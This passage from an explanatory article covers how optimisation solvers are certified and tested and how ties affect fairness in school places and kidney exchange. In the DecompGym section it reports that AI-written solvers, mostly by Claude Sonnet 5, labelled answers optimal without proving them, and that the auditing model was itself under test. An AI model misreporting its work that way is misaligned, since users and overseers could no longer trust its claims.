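The two formulations for seven elements prove the same thing, but the improved one uses known mathematical results to exclude many possibilities in advance. This made the certificate more than 100 times smaller.

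*Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (Looney, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of eight elements. Exact SCIP had previously solved it in about five days without writing a certificate, which would have been larger than a terabyte and too big for the checker. Looney and colleagues divided the problem into 38 parts, and viprchk accepted a certificate for each. The division has no certificate. Its correctness depends on theorems that the researchers proved in the ordinary way and on a script that checks that the parts cover the whole problem. They leave a certificate for this step to future work.

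### Proofs for shortcuts

VIPR's rules do not cover every shortcut that solvers take. Suppose twins live at the same address. Swapping their schools never changes the total travel time, so a solver can save work by considering only one of the two arrangements. This may exclude an optimal answer, but an equally good one always remains. VIPR's rules can't justify the step because they never allow a solver to exclude a feasible answer that ties with the best.

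VeriPB, a proof format and checker for problems in which every decision is yes or no, has rules for such steps. The solver logs its reasoning as it runs, VeriPB expands the log into small explicit steps, and CakePB, a formally verified checker, confirms them. According to CakeML, the annual international competitions for satisfiability solvers use its checkers to audit the entrants' results.

Such checking is especially useful when nobody has read the solver's code. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes experiments with automatically written satisfiability solvers. When one of these solvers uses VeriPB to show that a formula can never be true, the result counts only if VeriPB accepts the proof and CakePB then accepts the expanded version.

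*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) extends this approach to planning, where a certificate shows that no better sequence of actions reaches the goal. *PBLean* (2026) brings VeriPB proofs into Lean, so that mathematicians can use them as steps in longer proofs. It is slower than CakePB, taking about 200 seconds on one graph problem where CakePB took less than one. *A proof system for certifying symmetry and optimality reasoning in integer programming* gives similar rules for problems with larger whole numbers and fractions.

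Presolving, which simplifies the problem before the search, is harder to certify. SCIP 10.0's certificates prove optimality for the simplified problem. For the original problem, they let a tester check only that the final answer is feasible and has the stated value. If every decision is yes or no and all the data are whole numbers, a separate proof can cover the presolving too. The default settings turn on cutting planes, which also leave certificate files incomplete, according to SCIP's documentation. A tester should therefore ask which steps a certificate covers.

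### Certificates from closed solvers

Many organisations use commercial solvers such as Gurobi, whose code is secret and which don't supply certificates of this kind. In 2017, many users could do no more than run several solvers and compare the results. Agreement is some evidence, but two solvers can make the same rounding error.

Szeider (2026), in *VIPR Certificate Construction from Black-Box ILP Solvers*, found a way to build a certificate from outside. His program, Vorc, works as follows:

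1. Gurobi solves the instance in the normal way and returns its best answer.
2. Vorc starts its own branch and bound. For each case, it gives Gurobi the version with fractions allowed and asks for the multipliers.
3. Vorc turns the rounded multipliers into simple fractions, for example 1.3333333 into 4/3, and recalculates the bound exactly. If this fails, it tries fractions with larger denominators.
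4. Vorc writes each successful step into a VIPR file.

Gurobi's multipliers don't need to be exact, because even poor ones give a true bound if they have the right signs. An error in Gurobi can slow Vorc down, but it can't lead to a valid proof of a false result.

Szeider compared Vorc with SCIP's exact mode. On 69 artificial instances that both could certify, Vorc's certificates were on average about 14 times smaller. With an hour for each of the 223 standard MIPLIB instances, Vorc certified 21 and SCIP certified 33, including seven that both certified. Neither produced a certificate for the other 176. Certificate sizes varied widely. For markshare_4_0, Vorc's certificate took up about a gigabyte and SCIP's took up 4.8 gigabytes, while SCIP's certificate for another instance took up only 687 bytes.

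With Vorc, an outside tester who has the full data and a Gurobi licence can try to prove that a company's answer is optimal, even if the company's own solver produced no proof. But the tester has to solve the problem again, and Vorc's simple search has no cutting planes or presolving to speed it up.

A solver's maker could reduce this work by revealing some of the solver's decisions. In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) study whether exact arithmetic confirms the individual decisions of an ordinary solver. Szeider explains that their approach could complete a partial certificate by revisiting only the cases the solver had wrongly discarded.

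### Limits of certificates

If a city's problem is too large, the solver may finish with a gap of several per cent, or the proof may need more disk space than the tester has. A certificate also covers only one instance, so next year's allocation would need a new one.

Privacy is another obstacle. A VIPR file contains the whole problem, and even the short proof for three pupils requires all nine travel times. With travel times to enough schools, a reader could work out roughly where each child lives. For a kidney exchange, the file could reveal which patients and donors are compatible. The organisation could let a tester check the certificate on the organisation's own computers. It could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a valid certificate exists, but this takes much more computing.

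Certificates also depend on a formulation that somebody has already written. *RPX* (2026) presents certificates for cases where AI agents rewrite a formulation to make it easier to solve. These certificates prove that the new version matches the old one and that an answer to the new version can be translated back. Someone still has to check separately that the original formulation correctly expresses the written specification. The data also need checking, because the six numbers in the school example prove a bound only for the nine travel times as the city recorded them.

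## How is an optimiser tested when it gives no proof?

Many optimisers return an answer without a certificate. Some are neural networks trained to predict a solver's answers, so they have no chain of reasoning to record. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if someone could work out the correct output in theory but not in practice. A program that plans a large city's bus routes usually fits this description.

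One of Weyuker's suggestions was to write a second program, perhaps a simpler and slower one, and compare the results. Testers of optimisers also use several other substitutes for an oracle. Any of them can reveal a fault, but passing some of these tests is much stronger evidence that the optimiser is correct than passing others.

### Instances with a known best answer

A tester can start with instances small enough to solve by listing every answer. Eight pupils can be assigned to eight places in only 40,320 ways, which a computer can compare almost instantly. The tester can even try every instance within some limit. With three pupils, three schools with one place each, and journeys of one, two or three minutes, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible tables of travel times, with six allocations for each. If the program returns a total travel time longer than the minimum for any table, it has a fault.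 If it passes them all, the tester has proved it correct, but only for instances of that size and range. Tests this small will not reveal errors that build up over millions of calculations.

Faults that people notice on large instances can still show up on tiny ones. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) describes a program that takes an instance on which a solver fails and repeatedly deletes or simplifies parts of it, keeping each change only if the solver still fails. One instance with 3,117 decisions and 1,293 constraints shrank to seven decisions and four constraints in about 48 minutes. Another shrank from 653 decisions to four in a few seconds. But a tester who generated tiny instances at random might need a great many to find one that triggers the fault.

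For larger instances, the tester can choose the best answer first and build the problem around it. For school places, the tester picks an allocation to hide and gives every pupil and every school a number. The tester then sets the travel time for each pair in the hidden allocation to the sum of the pair's two numbers, and makes every other pair's travel time at least the sum of its own two numbers. The hidden allocation is optimal by the same argument as the 60-minute allocation, so the tester doesn't have to search for it.

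If the program returns a longer total, the tester knows exactly how far it fell short. A pass is less informative, because instances built this way may be easier than real ones. For example, if the tester makes all the other journeys very long, the hidden allocation sends every pupil to their nearest school, and even a crude program will find it.

### A second program or an easier problem

Weyuker's suggestion to compare two programs' outputs works especially well for optimisation. If two programs return feasible school allocations with totals of 60 and 65 minutes, the second is certainly not optimal, though the first may not be either. By contrast, if two hospital programs give a patient different sepsis scores, the disagreement doesn't show which score is wrong. Even when two allocation totals agree, both programs may still be wrong, for example because both programmers misread the same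 rule.

Xu, Wang and Meng (2026), in *AlgoWorlds*, used a second program to check the answers to their test of AI agents. They generated 120 instances of ten kinds of problem, including routing and assigning jobs to vehicles, and solved each with an exact algorithm, then again with a separately written exact program that used a different method. They kept an instance only if both programs found the same best answer and agreed that no other answer tied with it. Each instance appeared in the test in two forms, which made 240 cases.

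Seven language models had to collect the data for each case and choose an answer without running code or a solver. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were feasible in 97.5% of cases but optimal in only 38.2%, so a tester who checked only for broken rules would have passed nearly all of them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found the optimum in 38.6%. In one routing case, GPT-5.6 Sol collected all the information it needed and then chose a permitted route that cost 63% more than the best one.

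A tester who can't solve the real problem a second time can check the program's answer against the solution to an easier one. In the three-pupil example, the tester could ignore the limit on places and send each pupil to the nearest school. The total is then 10 + 20 + 20 = 50 minutes, and no permitted allocation can have a lower total. A program that reports 45 minutes has broken a rule or added up wrongly. If it reports 65, the optimality gap is 15 minutes, and a better allocation may or may not exist.

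### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a given way. Testers can check whether an optimiser follows the rule without knowing the right answer to any instance.

The simple program described earlier goes down a list and sends each pupil to the nearest school with a free place. We'll assume it breaks ties alphabetically. With the list 1, 2, 3, its total was 60 minutes. With the list 2, 1, 3, pupil 2 goes first and gets A, because A and B are equally close. Pupil 1 then gets B and pupil 3 gets C, for a total of 65. The best possible total can't depend on the order of the list, so the program doesn't always find it. Even without knowing the best total, a tester would know that the second allocation exceeds it by at least five minutes.

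The tester should compare totals, not allocations. The lists 3, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3 produce different allocations, but both take 60 minutes and are optimal. A tester who tried only those two lists would find no fault, so it is worth trying more.

Some relations are better than others at exposing a particular fault. If all of one pupil's journeys become five minutes longer, the best total must rise by exactly five, because every allocation includes exactly one of those journeys. The list program always passes this test, because each pupil's nearest school stays the same. The best total must also rise by five if every journey to school A becomes five minutes longer, because one pupil has to go there. This second test exposes the fault because the change alters the program's choices. With the list 2, 1, 3, pupil 2 now gets B, pupil 1 gets A and pupil 3 gets C, so the total stays at 65 when it should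 rise to 70.

A program can pass all these metamorphic tests and still give bad answers, because the tests only check that its answers are consistent with one another. For example, a program that always returned the worst allocation, at 85 minutes, would give the same total for any list order, and its total would rise by exactly five whenever it was supposed to.

### Faults in established solvers

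Widely used solvers contain faults that such tests can find. Hoen and his co-authors work on SCIP, which had more than a million lines of code by version 9.1. They list several kinds of fault. A solver may wrongly report that a problem has no feasible answer or that the objective can improve without limit, or it may return an "optimal" answer that breaks a constraint or is not the best.

One program checks the solver against an answer that the user knows is feasible, even if it isn't the best. If the solver reports that no allocation takes less than 70 minutes, but the user has one that takes 65, the solver is wrong. The program also checks that the solver's own answer obeys the constraints and has the value the solver reports. Early versions of the program helped with 24 of the 51 documented fixes to SCIP's integer programming between versions 8.0.1 and 8.1.1.

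One of those faults had gone unresolved for more than three years. A user had reported an instance that SCIP solved correctly with its default settings but wrongly with more aggressive presolving. Changing the settings should never change the best value, so this was also a metamorphic test. Hoen and colleagues used their program to switch settings back to their defaults wherever the error persisted, until only one presolving routine was left. That routine had calculated the largest possible value of part of a constraint as 153,600 instead of 313,600.

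Researchers have found similar faults in SMT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula about numbers or other data can be true. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) describes STORM, a program that creates new test formulas by altering existing ones. STORM found 29 previously unknown critical faults in three mature solvers. The developers confirmed all 29 and had already fixed 19. None of the original formulas had triggered these faults.

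A solver can also be correct but needlessly slow. In *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers*, Abbasi (2026) tested whether simplifying a formula made four solvers slower, which it should not. All four slowed down on some simplified formulas. The largest slowdown for each solver ranged from 1.8 times for Bitwuzla to 33.4 times for Z3.

These counts are good evidence that the tests work, but they don't measure how often a solver gives a wrong answer in ordinary use. The testers were deliberately looking for faults, and some of the faults they found may affect very few real problems.

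### Testing neural networks that predict the answer

Neural networks can suggest a travel route, or a plan for a power grid, much faster than a conventional solver. Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) applied metamorphic tests to several of these networks in *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*. One network, called POMO, plans round trips through a list of cities. Rotating or reflecting the map often changed the length of the trip POMO planned, even though it can't change the length of the shortest trip.

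| Number of cities | Average excess over the shortest trip | Tests in which rotating or reflecting the map changed the length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.023% | 12.7% |
| 50 | 0.126% | 50.1% |
| 100 | 0.348% | 89.5% |

In each of those tests, at least one of POMO's two trips was not the shortest. The averages show that most of the errors were tiny, so they might not matter to a haulage firm. A tester should therefore report both the number and size of violations. Another version of POMO tries all eight orientations of the map and keeps the best trip, which removes this problem. But with 100 cities, its trip length still changed in 23% of tests when the researchers added a second city at the same spot as an existing one.

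Before attributing a failed test to the network, the tester has to check that the relation holds. Adding a city halfway along one leg of the shortest trip should leave the trip's length unchanged, but the researchers rounded distances to whole numbers, which can break this rule. They solved both versions of each instance exactly and checked the rounded distances. Of 1,000 attempted tests with 100 cities, they could use only 578.

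Metamorphic tests can also help locate a fault. The network DIFUSCO looks for the largest group of points in a diagram with no two joined by a line. Adding a separate diagram, with no lines to the first, should not affect how many points it chooses in the first. In 35.6% of 250 tests, the number of chosen points changed in at least one of the two diagrams. DIFUSCO scaled its scores across all the points together, including those in separate diagrams. When Nair and colleagues made it scale each connected part separately, the failures disappeared, and its answers for the original 250 diagrams stayed the same.

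The results were worse for power grids. Microsoft's GridSFM-Open, which predicts how much each generator should produce, violated each of 13 relations on at least one of five grids, although one violation was borderline. On a small grid with 14 connection points, renumbering the points changed a prediction by 30 megavolt-amperes of reactive power, the kind that supports voltage. The model is meant for larger grids, but renumbering also changed its predictions on grids within its stated range. Copies of the network with random weights failed nearly the same tests, so the cause was its design, not its training. The researchers removed some of the inconsistencies but could not show that any repair preserved accuracy and feasibility on every grid.

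### Rare and deliberately hard instances

Benchmarks usually report an average, which can hide a serious failure. If an optimiser finds the cheapest answer to 999 instances and an answer twice as expensive as the cheapest to the thousandth, its average excess cost is only 0.1%. The benchmark may also not contain the bad instance. If a grid program fails only when 20 particular towns all have demand in the top tenth of their usual range, a tester who samples each town's demand independently will hit the failure about once in 10²⁰ samples. But real demand can rise everywhere at once on a cold evening, and an attacker can search for the bad combination.

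*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) uses a solver to look for the worst case. Each neuron in its neural networks passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so the whole network can be written as an integer program with one yes-or-no decision per neuron. The solver searches every permitted pattern of demand for the one that makes the network break a limit by the most. If it finishes with no optimality gap, that worst case is exact.

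They compared these worst cases with the largest violations in 100,000 sampled instances per grid, including the training data. The table gives the results for overloaded transmission lines.

| Connection points in the grid | Worst overload in the samples (megawatts) | Worst possible overload (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
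| 300 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On the 118-point grid, the true worst case was nearly 33 times as bad as the worst case in the samples. For the 57-point grid, the same method proved that no permitted pattern of demand could make the network overload a line. The method can also find the largest extra cost compared with the best plan, but this is harder, and the solver could not finish the calculation within three hours for the two largest grids.

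The worst cases lay at the edges of the range of demand in the training data, so Venzke and colleagues could reduce them by training a network on a wider range than it would face in use.

That work used a simplified model of how electricity flows. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to the full equations and to grids with up to 793 connection points. They calculated limits on what each network could output and penalised large worst-case violations during training. In networks that predict generator settings, this cut the worst violations of the generators' power limits by at least 55%.

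Such a guarantee limits how badly the network can break a rule, but the limit may still be too high for safe use. It also holds only for the range of inputs in the calculation, here demand between 60% and 100% of its normal level. A heatwave that pushed demand to 105% would fall outside that range.

### Optimisers written by AI

Language models can now write optimisation programs, which raises the question of whether checking the output is enough. *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to write solvers for 81 instances, using one of two prescribed methods that split a large problem into smaller parts. The 12 models made 1,429 attempts, including retries. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on every instance at the first attempt.

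The researchers checked that each program ran and that its answer was feasible and within 1% of the best. A language model also read the code to check whether it used the prescribed method and whether any claim of optimality was justified. This method audit rejected 108 attempts, 93 of which would have passed all the checks on the output. In 96 of the 108, the program reported its answer as optimal without proving it. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 92 of these, and no other model made the mistake more than twice.

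In one example, a factory cuts long pieces of stock into shorter ones and wants to use as few long pieces as possible. Claude Sonnet 5's program considered only some of the possible cutting patterns. It found the best plan that used those patterns, which needed 87 pieces, and reported it as optimal. The plan was in fact optimal, but the program had not ruled out a better one that used other patterns. After reading why the program was rejected, the model wrote a second one that ruled this out by comparing the 87 with the lower bound from a version of the problem that allows fractions. Both programs gave the same output, so a tester would have to read the code to see that only the second had proved its plan optimal.

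The factory would lose nothing on this order, but it might on the next if the first program labels a worse plan optimal. The researchers' own reference programs show that the risk is real. They labelled 27 answers "feasible" because they could not prove them optimal, and three of these turned out not to be the best.

The model that did the audit, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the models under test. Cheng and colleagues read its reasons for every rejection but did not check each verdict against the code. They did not review the programs it accepted, so nobody knows how many faulty ones it let through.

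A developer can also limit the damage that an automatically designed program can do. Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz (2026), in *From Intents to Algorithms*, used an automated search to find rules for sharing capacity in a communications network. The rules decide only which requests and routes come first. Separate, trusted code enforces the limits on capacity and delay, so a bad rule can waste capacity but can't overload a link. On 150 new cases, the best rule achieved on average about 96% of what an exact solver could. If the trusted code is correct, every solution stays within the limits, but the 96% is only an average over those 150 cases.

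### What an outsider can run

An outsider who can submit instances and see the results can test a program without access to its code, using small instances, instances with a hidden best answer, and metamorphic relations. The tester needs to know the objective and the constraints, or enough of them to be sure that a relation should hold. For example, if a city deliberately favours families who apply early, the order of the list should affect the result.

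Often an outsider can't submit anything and sees only one finished allocation. With the full data and the rules, they can solve the problem with another program or calculate a bound, without running the city's software. Even partial data may be enough to disprove a claim of optimality. For example, if two families can show that swapping schools would break no rule and would shorten their combined journeys, an allocation meant to minimise total travel is not optimal.

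Black-box access is not enough for a method audit, which requires the code, or for the worst-case guarantees, which require the network's weights.

The choice of test also matters if the company might cheat. An instance with three pupils is obviously a test, and the company could use a better solver for it than it normally uses. A real instance with its list shuffled or its pupils renumbered looks much more like ordinary work.

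## Can an optimal answer be wrong or unfair?

Two answers can score equally well on the stated objective but treat people quite differently. The objective may also leave out something that matters. A test that checks only whether the program found the best value will miss both problems.

### Ties

In the earlier example with three pupils, two allocations each have a total travel time of 60 minutes. Pupils 1, 2 and 3 travel for 10, 20 and 30 minutes in one, and for 15, 25 and 20 minutes in the other. Both are equally good under the objective, so whether pupil 3 travels for 30 minutes or 20 may depend on the order in which a clerk entered the pupils, or on a detail of the solver's code that nobody at the city has read.

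The choice between tied allocations can also change the result of a fairness test. Suppose pupil 3 lives in a poor district and the other two live in a rich one. The city could prove either of two allocations optimal. In the first, the journeys take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, so pupil 3 travels 15 minutes longer than the average of the other two. In the second, they take 15, 25 and 20 minutes, so there is no gap.

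*Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which solvers break a tie the same way every time for no clear reason. A school has three places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only come together. It can fill its places in four ways: with the three single applicants, or with the twins and any one of the others. The commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX, on their default settings, always chose the three single applicants, whatever the order of the input, so the twins never got in. Shuffling the list, which exposed a faulty program in an earlier example, would reveal nothing here because the answer never changes and is always optimal.

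The school could draw lots instead. If each of the four answers had the same chance of being drawn, the twins would get in 75% of the time and each single applicant 50%, because the twins appear in three of the answers and each single applicant in only two. If the answer that admits all three single applicants had a 40% chance and each of the other answers 20%, all five children would have a 60% chance of getting in.

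### Near-ties in electricity markets

If the city accepts any answer within 10% of the best, the solver may also return the 65-minute allocation, with journeys of 15, 20 and 30 minutes. The total is only five minutes higher, but pupils 1 and 3 both get the longer of the two journeys that the optimal allocations would give them.

In electricity markets, such differences affect companies' earnings. In many wholesale markets, generator owners submit their costs and operating limits a day ahead, and the market operator uses these to find the cheapest schedule. In *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (1997), Johnson, Oren and Svoboda used 17 generators and demand data from the Pacific Gas and Electric Company, and found that schedules with almost the same total cost could give individual generators very different profits.

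Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren looked at the question again in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment* (2008), using the costs and limits that owners had submitted for all 276 generators New England's grid operator could schedule. The cheapest schedule for one day cost $8,074,003. They then used an older, approximate method to produce eleven more schedules, which cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more. In each of these, between 109 and 141 generators earned a different amount, after their stated costs, than under the cheapest schedule. In one hour, all eleven schedules also gave an electricity price more than $45 per megawatt-hour too high.

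Schedules much closer to the optimum still treated generators unequally. A branch-and-bound solver found five schedules that cost within 0.005% of the cheapest before it reached the optimum. Two generators had submitted identical costs and limits, and under the cheapest schedule both lost $90.70 on each megawatt-hour they produced. In each of the five near-optimal schedules, one made that loss and the other made none.

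Most market operators make extra payments to cover such losses. The five schedules came from a simplified model, in which these payments left every generator within two cents per megawatt-hour of its earnings under the cheapest schedule. When Sioshansi and colleagues used the operator's complete model, which included the transmission network and several kinds of reserve, the differences were larger despite the payments. They also did not shrink steadily as the schedules improved. A schedule 0.13% short of the best changed generators' earnings by $0.04 per megawatt-hour on average and $0.32 at most, while one only 0.06% short changed them by $0.20 on average and $5.61 at most.

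Solvers are much faster now than in 2008, and an operator that closes the gap completely will avoid these differences unless several schedules tie. But an operator that stops at a small gap can't assume the effect on each company is small.

### Who gets a kidney

A kidney exchange can often reach the maximum number of transplants in many ways, and the choice between them can decide who receives one. Patients usually swap donors in groups of two or three, because the operations must happen at the same time so that nobody can back out. Altruistic donors, who have no particular patient in mind, can start longer chains.

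In 50 simulated instances with 70 patient–donor pairs each, Demeulemeester and colleagues found that an average of 29.5 pairs took part in some optimal plans but not in others. In practice, a programme carries out whichever plan its solver returns. Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues point out in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs* that the plan returned can depend on the order of the input and on how the programmers implemented the optimisation. They propose a lottery over all the optimal plans. This doesn't reduce the total number of transplants, because every plan in the lottery has the maximum number.

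The programme then has to choose the probabilities. It often can't give everyone an equal chance, for instance because one patient is in every optimal plan and another is in only a few. A common alternative, leximin, makes the smallest chance as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, tested leximin lotteries on 25 instances drawn from an American programme's records, each with 200 pairs and 10 altruistic donors. Pairs that a standard solver practically never chose had a one-in-five chance of being chosen in the lottery. Computing the lottery for one instance took about ten seconds on a laptop.

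Shuffling the input before each run is simpler, and Chang and colleagues found that it often did nearly as well. They simulated 25 months of arrivals, with swaps of two or three pairs. Both methods cut the average wait of the patients who received a transplant from 2.94 months to 2.80, and neither reduced the number of transplants. But shuffling guarantees nothing to the pair with the worst chances. In almost all the 70-pair instances that Demeulemeester and colleagues tested, it gave that pair less than 5% of the chance it could have had under the best lottery. The two studies may disagree partly because they allowed different kinds of exchange. They also measured different things, and the average wait can fall while one pair is still left out nearly every time.

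### Reporting the range

A single answer doesn't show how much depended on a tie. Demeulemeester and colleagues describe a way to find out, which a tester with the full data and formulation could use:

1. Solve the problem, and record the best value and who was selected.
2. For each person, add a constraint that reverses their result, and solve the problem again.
3. If the best value stays the same, that person's result depends on the tie. If the value gets worse, or no feasible answer is left, every optimal answer treats the person in the same way.

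This method sorts people into those selected in every optimal answer, in none, or in only some. For n people, it runs the solver at most n + 1 times. With 70 kidney pairs it took about a second, compared with 0.03 seconds to find one optimal plan.

For a quantity such as a journey time, the tester fixes the total at its optimum and then finds each person's best and worst outcome. In the school example, the ranges are 10 to 15 minutes for pupil 1, 20 to 25 for pupil 2, and 20 to 30 for pupil 3. Before calculating the ranges, the tester should check the formulation for constraints that exclude some of the optimal answers. Programmers often add these to save time, and they can make the ranges look narrower than they are.

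A tester may also want the range of a statistic about the whole allocation, such as the gap between the two districts. *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention* (Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar, 2026) shows that this is easy for additive statistics, which are sums of one number for each matched pair. The tester can find the exact range over all the optimal matchings by solving only two more assignment problems. The paper is about tests of AI agents, in which a program matches the steps of one run with the steps of another, but matching steps has the same mathematical form as matching pupils to schools.

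The tester can reuse the six numbers that proved the 60-minute bound. Optimal allocations use only pairs whose two numbers add up to exactly the travel time. Six of the nine pairs qualify: pupil 1 with school A or B, pupil 2 with B or C, and pupil 3 with A or C. The tester deletes the other three pairs and looks for the allocations with the smallest and largest gap between the districts. The gap ranges from 0 to 15 minutes.

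Including near-optimal answers makes the task much harder. The tester has to keep the total travel time below a limit while making a different sum as large or small as possible. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard in general, which follows from older work on finding shortest routes under a limit. A tester can still try the procedure of Demeulemeester and colleagues on a particular instance, loosening the constraint to allow near-optimal answers.

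The average of a statistic is harder to find than its range, even when only optimal matchings are included. Calculating the average exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, but randomised methods can approximate it well.

Zhang and colleagues found that ties changed the conclusions of real tests. They examined 1,586 pairs of differing agent runs to see whether the differences came early or late. Two equally valid ways of breaking ties gave different answers for 55.9% of the pairs. When they compared one run with itself, its repeated identical steps allowed 32 optimal matchings, and a score for whether the steps came in a consistent order could be anything from 0 to 1 depending on the matching. They recommend that testers report the exact range if they can calculate it, and otherwise give a random estimate with its sampling error,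 or no result, rather than a single figure that depends on a hidden tie-break.

The range is also useful if the tester suspects favouritism. An official who wanted to get pupil 1 into school A could pick the allocation with journeys of 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the proof that it was optimal would still be valid. The range would show that the official had a choice, but not why they chose that allocation.

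### The right answer to the wrong question

Even if only one answer is optimal, it may be optimal for the wrong objective. Suppose two schools have one place each. Pupil 1 lives 5 minutes from school A and 25 from school B, and pupil 2 lives 25 minutes from A and 40 from B. Sending pupil 1 to A and pupil 2 to B gives the smallest total travel time, 45 minutes, but pupil 2 travels for 40 of them. If the city wants to make the longest journey as short as possible, it should swap the pupils, so that both travel for 25 minutes. A solver can prove that each answer is optimal for its own objective.

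*Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a study for the Dutch kidney exchange programme that examined what would happen if the programme's first aim were to maximise quality-adjusted life-years instead of the number of transplants. Quality-adjusted life-years take account of both how long and how well patients live. The results suggested that the programme would lose at most one transplant a year, while the life-years of the selected patients would rise significantly.

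A missing constraint can make an optimal answer useless. Suppose pupil 3 in the larger example uses a wheelchair, and school A has stairs at every entrance. If nobody wrote this down, a solver can still send pupil 3 to A and prove the allocation optimal. A tester who checks the answer against the written constraints will find nothing wrong. To find the mistake, they would have to compare the formulation with the law and with what school staff know.

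Wrong data can cause the same problem. If a clerk types 12 minutes instead of 20 for pupil 2's journey to school A, the 65-minute allocation will appear to take 57 minutes, less than any other. Changing pupil 2's number from 15 to 12 adapts the proof to this error. The six numbers then add up to 57 and all nine comparisons with the recorded travel times still hold, so the certificate is valid even though the allocation takes five minutes longer than necessary.

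A tester can look for such errors by measuring some of the journeys independently. The tester can also work out how wrong a figure would have to be to change the answer. Here, the 65-minute allocation would look best only if the recorded journey were below 15 minutes, so an error of two or three minutes would not have changed the answer.

People may also supply wrong data on purpose. Sioshansi and colleagues repeat the 1997 study's warning that owners may profit by misstating their generators' costs or limits. The operator would then find the best schedule for the misstated costs and limits instead of the real ones.

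### Ways to include fairness

Suppose the city with two pupils decides that very long journeys are unfair. It could add this to the formulation as a constraint, as part of the objective or as a tie-break.

| Method | Resulting journeys | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint: no journey may exceed 30 minutes | 25 and 25 minutes | Five more minutes in total; a limit of 20 minutes would leave no feasible answer |
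| Part of the objective: minimise the total plus w times the longest journey | 25 and 25 minutes if w is above 1/3; 5 and 40 if it is below | Five more minutes in total if w is above 1/3; someone has to choose w |
| Tie-break: among the answers with the smallest total, choose the one with the shortest longest journey | 5 and 40 minutes | None, but it changes nothing here because there is no tie |

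With the three pupils, the tie-break does help, because it selects the 60-minute allocation in which nobody travels for more than 25 minutes.

Kidney programmes widely use tie-breaks. According to the 2025 survey, Spain's programme first maximises the number of transplants. Among the plans that achieve this, it selects those with the most separate exchanges, then those with the most alternatives if a donor falls ill or a match fails, and finally those with the highest total score. The later steps never reduce the number of transplants, but they can't help a patient who isn't in any of the plans with the most transplants.

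Giving every such patient some chance can slightly reduce the number of transplants. Chang and colleagues prove that if each swap involves at most three pairs, any pair able to join a swap can be included in a plan with at most three fewer transplants than the maximum. In about half of their 25 instances, plans with at most one fewer transplant were enough to give every such pair a chance.

When fairness is part of the objective, the number of transplants given up for it depends on how the programme measures fairness. Suppose pair 2 can either swap with pair 1, which gives two transplants, or join pairs 3 and 4 in a three-way exchange, which gives three. Always choosing the three-way exchange gives the most transplants, but pair 1 never gets one. A leximin lottery chooses each option half the time and gives 2.5 transplants on average. A lottery that maximises the product of everyone's chances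 chooses the three-way exchange two-thirds of the time, which gives 2.67 transplants on average and leaves pair 1 with a one-in-three chance.

Some measures of fairness give absurd results when used alone. Chang and colleagues note that a plan with no transplants scores as perfectly equal on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022) therefore look for lotteries over possible plans that balance fairness against the expected number of transplants. Demeulemeester and colleagues object that such a lottery can still include undesirable plans. They would allow only plans within a fixed fraction of the maximum, and then make the lottery over those plans as fair as possible.

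Programmes also have to decide whether to be fair to groups or to individuals. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) proposes balancing the chances of protected groups among patients who are about equally hard to match. But *Fairness Without Discrimination* points out that fairness between groups can hide differences between individuals, while fairness to individuals takes more resources to compute.

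### What a tester can add to a political choice

None of these calculations shows which rule is fair. European kidney programmes rank their aims in different orders, so the same patients could get different results in two countries even if both solvers worked perfectly. No test can show which country is right, because the countries disagree about what matters most. The methods of Demeulemeester and colleagues apply only once a decision-maker has decided which answers are equally desirable. They also ask whether a lottery should give the twins a better chance merely because they appear in more of the optimal answers, which is a judgement that mathematics can't settle.

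A tester can still find out how each rule affects the number of transplants and who receives them. If a programme refuses to give hard-to-match patients priority because other patients would lose transplants, a tester with the data can check that claim by running the algorithm with and without the priority and counting the transplants. The 2025 survey reports that the loss shrinks towards zero when there are many altruistic donors, but that with one early method it could become arbitrarily bad as the permitted exchanges got longer. The answer for one programme may therefore be wrong for another.

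Vidal and Ferry describe a similar situation with predictive models. Many models may be almost equally accurate but differ in how fairly they treat people, so we have to choose among them. If a lender says that a fairer model would be less accurate, a tester can refute this by finding a model that is just as accurate and is fairer by the lender's own definition.

A tester can also check that an organisation follows the rule it has announced. The tester can learn almost nothing about a lottery's probabilities from one draw, so the organisation would have to share the list of possible plans and their probabilities beforehand. The tester could then confirm that every plan is optimal and add up each patient's chances. Demeulemeester and colleagues note that the list needs at most one more plan than there are people to reproduce each person's chances under any lottery over optimal plans, so 71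 plans are enough for 70 kidney pairs.

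## What happened when outsiders examined real allocation algorithms?

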